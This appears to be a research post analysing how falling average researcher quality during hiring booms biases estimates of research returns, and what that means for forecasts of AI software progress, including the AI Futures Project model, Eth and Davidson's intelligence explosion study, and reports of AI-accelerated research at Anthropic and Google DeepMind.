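Citation counts tend to be biased in the other direction, because papers take years to collect citations and newcomers have few. Suppose, as an extreme case, that everyone with less than three years in the field gets a score of zero. When growth speeds up from 5% to 30% a year, the share of these newcomers eventually rises from 14% to 59%, as calculated earlier, and average quality appears to fall by about half even if every newcomer is excellent. Besiroglu and colleagues' network reduces this bias by using other information about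 newcomers. However, it was trained on papers published up to 2021, and a prestigious affiliation may mean something different once a company has greatly expanded its staff.

Years of experience are easy to count, and the same rule applies to everyone, but the rule may be wrong. If only time in machine learning counts, a physicist with ten years of research experience starts at zero. If all research counts, ten years spent on methods that deep learning replaced count as much as ten years spent on deep learning. The biomedical evidence even leaves open whether the weight on experience should be positive.

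Following a fixed group through the boom, such as 500 researchers who were productive before it, avoids comparing different people. If their output holds steady while the field's output per head falls, that suggests dilution or a heavier burden of knowledge. If their output falls just as much, duplication or harder problems are more likely. Of these methods, this one comes closest to explaining Besiroglu's crowding effect.

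Tracking a fixed group of top researchers can also give misleading estimates. People with outstanding records have usually been lucky as well as good. Suppose the group produced three times the average in the year used to select it, and half of that lead was luck. Its output would then fall by a third the next year even if nothing else changed, so the comparison has to start after the selection period. Established researchers also put their names on papers that newcomers mostly wrote, which inflates their measured output, and many have joined companies that publish little, which lowers it.

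Companies could avoid the last two problems by using internal records of who designed and ran which experiments. They could compare people hired before a hiring surge with people hired during it, after the same number of months in the job and with similar computing budgets. Performance ratings would be a poor substitute if managers grade on a curve, because the average rating would stay the same however much the staff had changed.

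## What dilution changes in forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters estimate r by comparing past progress with past headcount, then apply it to a projected number of researchers. Ignoring dilution distorts both steps, and the errors cancel only if the future workforce changes in the same way as the past one did.

In the opening example, headcount and technology both grew tenfold while average quality halved, so using headcount gave an r of 1 instead of about 1.43. How much this underestimate matters depends on where the next increase in research comes from.

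### If hiring continues as before

If headcount grows tenfold again and average quality halves again, a forecast based on headcount gives a tenfold improvement in technology. Effective research input grows only fivefold, but with r at 1.43 that also gives a tenfold improvement. The headcount forecast is right because the past trend it extends already includes the dilution.

This assumes that quality falls by the same proportion with each tenfold increase in headcount. If quality stops falling, the second expansion improves technology 27-fold. If quality falls by three quarters instead of half, technology improves only 3.7-fold. A steeper fall is a real possibility because, if ability is log-normally distributed, dilution gets worse as a field takes a larger share of the talent pool.

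The two versions differ slightly when the pace of hiring changes, even if dilution continues as before. If headcount growth halves, both predict that progress will eventually slow by half, but in the corrected version progress takes about 1.4 times as long to reach that rate.

### If hiring stops

When a field stops growing, its newcomers gain experience and fewer beginners replace them. The earlier rough figures for machine learning were growth of 17% a year, 10% of researchers leaving each year, and people in their first three years getting half as much done as everyone else. With these figures, if the field starts hiring only enough people to replace those who leave, the share of newcomers falls from 54% to 26% within three years, and average quality rises by 19%.

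Someone measuring research input by headcount would see no growth over those three years. The actual gain is smaller than the 60% that continued hiring would have added, and it happens only once. It would be smaller still if many newcomers had already done research elsewhere.

The effect could be larger in a company. Suppose a company doubled its staff in each of the last two years and then froze hiring. Three quarters of its staff would be new. If these recruits were half as productive as their colleagues at the time of the freeze, caught up over the next two years, and nobody left, effective input would rise by 60%. Most of them probably need to learn the company's code and methods more than they need to learn research, so 60% is an upper limit.

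Fixed ability doesn't recover in this way, but the error in r still matters. With a constant research input, technology grows more slowly as the easier discoveries run out. By the time technology has doubled, its growth rate is 50% of the starting rate if φ is 0, the value implied by headcount, and 62% if φ is 0.30. Recovery, where it occurs, and the error in r both make progress faster than the headcount forecast.

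### If AI systems do the research

Running more copies of an AI system doesn't lower their average quality, because every copy is the same program. If such systems replace human researchers, the dilution that lowered the estimate of r stops, and a forecast based on that estimate will underestimate the speed of progress.

Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of hardware, and each doubling of their efficiency doubles the number of copies. If λ is 1, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, five doublings take 60 months when r is 1. They take 41 months when r is 1.43, because each doubling then takes 81% as long as the one before.

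The dilution in that example is severe. On the milder pay-based estimate, quality falls by 12% for each tenfold increase in headcount, so the corrected r is 1.06 and five doublings take about 56 months.

Copies of one program may also duplicate one another's work more than people do, since they have the same training and tend to have the same ideas. If λ fell from 1 to 0.7, r would fall from 1.43 back to 1, cancelling the whole correction. AI systems might instead coordinate better than people and waste less effort. Past data on human researchers can't show which effect is larger.

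### Eth and Davidson's adjustments

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made a forecast of this third kind in Forethought's March 2025 study of a software intelligence explosion. They asked whether AI software would improve faster and faster once AI systems did all the research, even without more hardware. Their answer depends on whether r is above 1.

They start from an r of 1.4 for computer vision, estimated from author counts. They cross-check it against algorithms in general, whose efficiency on large problems improved by a median of 28% a year. Between 1970 and 2014, programming jobs in the United States grew about 12-fold, bachelor's degrees in computer science about 25-fold and master's degrees about 20-fold. They treat all three as growth of around 7% a year. Compared with the 28% efficiency growth, this gives an r of about 4, which they caution against relying on much.

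Measured in logs, programming jobs give an r of about 4.4 and bachelor's degrees give about 3.4. Degrees are the count most exposed to dilution, because average ability among graduates falls as more people go to college.

Eth and Davidson then adjust their estimate for what the vision data leave out:

| Step | Effect on r |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate from computer vision | 1.4 |
| Other software gains that multiply with better training, such as fine-tuning and faster running | up to 2 times higher |
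| New capabilities that efficiency figures miss | plausibly 2 times higher |
| Best guess while hardware keeps growing | about 1 to 4 |
| Best guess with hardware fixed | about 0.5 to 2 |

The last step allows for the possibility that growing computing power, rather than researchers, produced much of the past progress. Researchers may also have been picking the easiest discoveries at each new scale of hardware, which they couldn't keep doing if the scale stopped growing. Eth and Davidson expect r to fall eventually regardless, because software must have some physical limit.

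None of these steps corrects for researcher quality. The mild pay-based correction would raise the starting figure from 1.4 to about 1.5. The severe correction used earlier for OpenAI, which assumes that effective input grows two thirds as fast as headcount, would raise it to 2.1, though such a steep decline in quality is implausible for computer vision.

Even a small correction can matter when r is near the threshold of 1. Suppose r is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 2 on a log scale, so it has a 50% chance of exceeding 1. The mild correction, which multiplies r by 1.06, raises that chance to 54%, and the severe one, which multiplies r by 1.5, raises it to 79%. Each of Eth and Davidson's two upward adjustments could have a larger effect than the severe correction.

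They treat the time needed to train new systems separately from r. Training a leading model can take months, which would delay the feedback loop. They expect the delay is more likely to slow an explosion than to prevent it, because better algorithms can also shorten training.

### What "a million AI researchers" means

Forecasts often describe a future AI workforce as equivalent to some number of human researchers. Eth and Davidson write that the hardware used to train a leading system could soon run many millions of copies of it, equal to millions of "top-notch human researchers" if each copy matches a top person. They compare this with the perhaps hundreds of thousands of people who now do AI software research, most of whom don't work on the most advanced systems and aren't close to the limits of human ability. The two workforces therefore differ in quality as well as number.

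The difference can be large. Under strict sorting with Pareto ability and α = 3, a million AI systems would have these equivalents:

| Each AI system matches | Equivalent number of average researchers |
|---|---|
| The marginal entrant | 670,000 |
| The average researcher | 1 million |
| A researcher at the threshold of the top 1 in 10,000 | 14 million |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of about 21, or 4.4 doublings. Eth and Davidson estimate that AI software doubles in efficiency about every six months. At that rate, systems that match the marginal entrant would need a little over two years of efficiency gains to supply as much research, by this measure, as systems that match the top person do at the start.

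How much research AI copies can do also depends on how much computation each one needs. Eth and Davidson point out that the first systems able to automate research might need thousands of seconds of computation to do what a human expert does in one second. Ten million copies might then do only as much work as a few thousand experts. They expect the computation needed to fall quickly afterwards.

A similar problem affects forecasts that don't count researchers. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measures an AI's "time horizon" by how long people take to do the tasks the AI can complete. If an expert needs four hours for a task and an average programmer needs eight, the same AI has a horizon of four or eight hours depending on whom METR timed. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind the model, notes that the people METR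 timed on longer tasks tended to be more skilled. He guesses that this and other flaws in the method don't make a huge difference.

### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tries to avoid converting quality into numbers of people. Its model, published in December 2025, separates coding from "research taste", which means skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. More coding lets a company run experiments faster, and better taste makes each experiment worth more:

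research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

Throughput depends on coding labour and on computing power for experiments. The model raises coding labour to a power of about 0.5 to allow for the difficulty of working in parallel, then combines it with computing power so that a shortage of either partly limits what the other can contribute.

In the model, researchers' taste follows a log-normal distribution with a median of 1 and a 99.9th percentile of 3.7. This implies a standard deviation of about 0.42 in log taste and an average taste of 1.09. The spread is wider than Ekerdt and Wu found for research-specific ability, but small compared with the spread of scientists' publication counts.

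As AI systems improve, they replace the judgment of people whose taste is worse than theirs, which reverses dilution by raising average taste. If an AI at the median replaced the judgment of everyone below it, average taste would rise by 12%. If an AI at the 99.9th percentile replaced everyone's judgment, average taste would rise about 3.4-fold.

The group prefers this approach to an earlier model by Davidson and Houlden, which expresses improvements as additional parallel workers. The two units give very different results. Raising everyone's taste from 1 to 3.7 multiplies research effort by 3.7. The same increase from coding would take about 14 times as much labour if computing power were never a bottleneck, and far more if it were.

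#### How dilution would affect it

In the model, human researchers have a fixed distribution of taste, so hiring more of them adds labour without lowering average quality. This assumption could make ideas look harder to find than they are, as in the headcount estimates of r.

Whether improving taste alone can make progress accelerate depends on two numbers. β measures how much harder software progress gets as software improves, and corresponds to 1−φ. m is the number of times AI taste doubles for each doubling of effective computing power (the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the software). Each doubling of research speed takes 2^(β/m − 1) times as long as the last. At the median values, β = 0.315 and m = 0.248, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, so taste alone does not make progress accelerate. It does in 38% of the simulations.

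Suppose the model's β is estimated from past growth rates, with average human taste held constant. If taste actually fell by 12% for each tenfold increase in staff, then at OpenAI's growth rate it fell by a little under 5% a year. With software efficiency tripling each year, β would be about 0.27, and each doubling would take 7% longer than the one before, instead of 20% longer. If taste had fallen by 7% a year, the doublings would not get longer.

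Dilution has a much larger effect here than it had on the estimate of r that included computing power, because taste multiplies all research effort in this model. Weaker coders would matter much less. But the calculation holds only if the average employee's taste determines which experiments a company runs. A commenter on the model objected that the best few people probably contribute more than their share of the average suggests, because they set the research direction. The modellers replied that they had meant to replace the simple average but ran out of time. If a few leaders choose the experiments, hiring thousands of less able people hardly affects the company's taste, and the correction to β mostly disappears.

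#### Milestones measured against people

The model's milestones also depend on which people the AI has to match. A "superhuman AI researcher" has to match the research taste of a staff in which everyone is as skilled as the top researcher. The next milestone, a "superintelligent AI researcher", has to exceed the top researcher by twice the gap between the top and median researchers.

Hiring weaker people would lower the median and widen that gap. If the median fell by 10% while the top stayed the same, the taste required for the second milestone would rise by about 23%, even if AI had not changed. The modellers' definition of general superintelligence avoids this problem by comparing AI with the median professional there would be if everyone who took a standard college admission test trained for the job. They explain that the requirement would otherwise depend on each profession's size and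 competence.

Another milestone, the "automated coder", has the opposite problem. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines it as the point when a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A company with weaker engineers would reach that point sooner. The update also moved Kokotajlo's median date for the milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

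In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two other ways to forecast when the automated coder will arrive, one based on AI revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up engineers at AI companies. They prefer the second, which still depends partly on who the engineers are, because the same tool may help a beginner and an expert by different amounts.

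In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They revised the forecast because of new evidence about how much AI was speeding up research. The revision was larger than any plausible correction for staff quality.

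METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) does not treat taste and software engineering as separate skills. The paper therefore uses its model only to predict when AI will automate research, not how fast progress would be afterwards. If superhuman taste made research vastly more efficient, later progress could be faster than the model suggests.

### Laboratories with fewer or weaker staff

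In the AI Futures Project's equations, if a laboratory loses half its coders, its coding input falls by 29% after allowing for the difficulty of working in parallel. Its research effort falls by less than that, because its computing power is unchanged. If the laboratory instead keeps all its people but their research taste halves, its research effort also halves.

Losing people at random would therefore do much less harm than an equal proportional decline in judgment. This difference depends on the model's assumptions, which have little evidence behind them. A survey of 12 people gives some support to the assumed spread of taste, but the modellers advise taking it "with a huge grain of salt". The answers implied that each standard deviation of skill raises taste by about the same proportion near the top of the range as across its upper half. This supports the shape of the distribution but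 does not show that 3.7 is the right figure for the 99.9th percentile.

The modellers also estimated how much faster progress would be with unlimited coding labour and the same computing power. Their 90% range was 2 to 201 times the current speed. At the low end, the quality of the last few thousand hires would hardly matter, because even unlimited labour would only double the speed of progress. At the high end, a shortage of coding labour severely limits progress, so dilution could slow it considerably.

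The earlier AI 2027 forecast used a stronger thought experiment, in which a "superhuman coder" had to match a company where every coder was as good as the best one, worked 30 times as fast and had 30 copies. Speed and copying alone give 900 times as much coding labour. Raising everyone to the level of the best would multiply this further, depending on how diluted the original staff was.

Ho and Whitfill argue that adding researchers must eventually stop helping, since even infinitely many copies of an outstanding researcher could not make unlimited progress in five minutes. They would have to wait for experiments to finish. The standard idea production function has no such limit, so it can exaggerate the effect of suddenly adding a million AI researchers, whatever their quality.

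A more recent thought experiment concerns research done with weaker AI models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model in their own research. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested this proposal in the AI Futures Project's latest forecasting model. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are short because the company keeps working with its previous model, which is only slightly worse.

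By this reasoning, a small fall in the quality of research labour delays a company by months rather than years. This result depends on all of the model's assumptions, and an AI model that is a few weeks out of date may be closer in quality to its successor than a marginal recruit is to the average researcher.

### When AI does part of the work

Headcount was an imperfect measure of research input even when people did all the work. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate used ratings from Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work.

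If Claude did 26% of the research work and people did the other 74%, working as much as before, total research input was about 35% higher than it would have been without Claude. If Anthropic's staff grew as fast as OpenAI's had, dilution at the mild pay-based rate would have reduced average quality by only about 2% over those six months. AI assistance would therefore have changed research input more than ten times as much as dilution.

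AI assistance also biases r in the opposite direction from dilution. On these assumptions, true research input grew about 1.65 times as fast as headcount, measured in logs, so estimating r from headcount would give a value about 65% too high. A forecaster who corrected for dilution but ignored AI assistance would make the estimate worse.

However, AI systems that lead a quarter of the work may produce less than a quarter of its value. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's model passed on one researcher's view that AI systems already wrote more than 70% of Anthropic's code in October 2025, but that most of it was low-value. AI can make people attempt many small tasks they would once have skipped. Counting lines of code then has the same flaw as counting researchers, because the total grows while the average contribution falls.

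Google DeepMind's experience supports this caution. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, published by Decrypt in October 2026, reported that the laboratory had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. In late November, however, The News International covered an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

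METR found more acceleration at Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) draws on internal data on models, computing and staffing, as well as employee surveys and interviews. According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If that means 80% of the increase on a log scale, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

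The estimate is imprecise, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. AI may have improved faster on tasks with clear answers than on the open-ended work that research requires.

Staff quality could affect how much of the acceleration in research is due to AI. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Progress must be twice as fast as its fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the speed-up must plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from growth in computing or other inputs. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. Hiring would explain less of the speed-up,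 and AI more, if new recruits were weaker than headcount implies, but hiring would explain more if high pay attracted better people.

AI could also change how much the quality of human researchers matters. In the opening example, the 1,000 original researchers have a quality of 1 and the 9,000 newcomers average 0.44. If AI tools brought every newcomer up to 0.8, average quality would rise from 0.5 to 0.82. If AI systems as good as the original researchers replaced the newcomers one for one, human headcount would fall by 90% while effective research input doubled. But if AI did the routine work and left people to choose the direction of research, differences in people's judgment would matter more.

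### When computing power sets the pace

One objection to all of these forecasts is that AI research depends mainly on experiments, which depend on computing power. If a company already has more good ideas than it can test, another thousand researchers may add nothing, however good they are. Past growth in headcount would then have had little effect on progress, and correcting it for quality would change the forecasts very little.

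Eth and Davidson take this objection seriously but think researchers could work around it. More efficient software reduces the computing each experiment needs, so the same hardware can run more of them. Researchers can also learn from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. A large supply of AI labour could catch mistakes before an experiment starts, stop it once the result is clear, and work on methods that need little computing. But small experiments may still not reveal which ideas work at the largest scale.

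METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in the computing used for training did not explain Anthropic's acceleration, which is evidence against the simplest version of the objection. But Anthropic may have had more computing available for experiments. Google DeepMind attributed the above-trend result of one of its recent models to computing and organizational investment.

When computing is scarce, additional staff are worth less and good judgment is worth more, because every badly chosen experiment uses capacity that a better one could have used. Given the AI Futures Project's figures for how much research taste varies, experiments chosen by the best tenth of researchers would be worth almost twice as much as those chosen by randomly selected researchers. A company can hire many weaker researchers without slowing down if it can identify the best ones and give them most of its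 computing power, but if it divides computing equally among its staff, every below-average recruit would reduce its research output.
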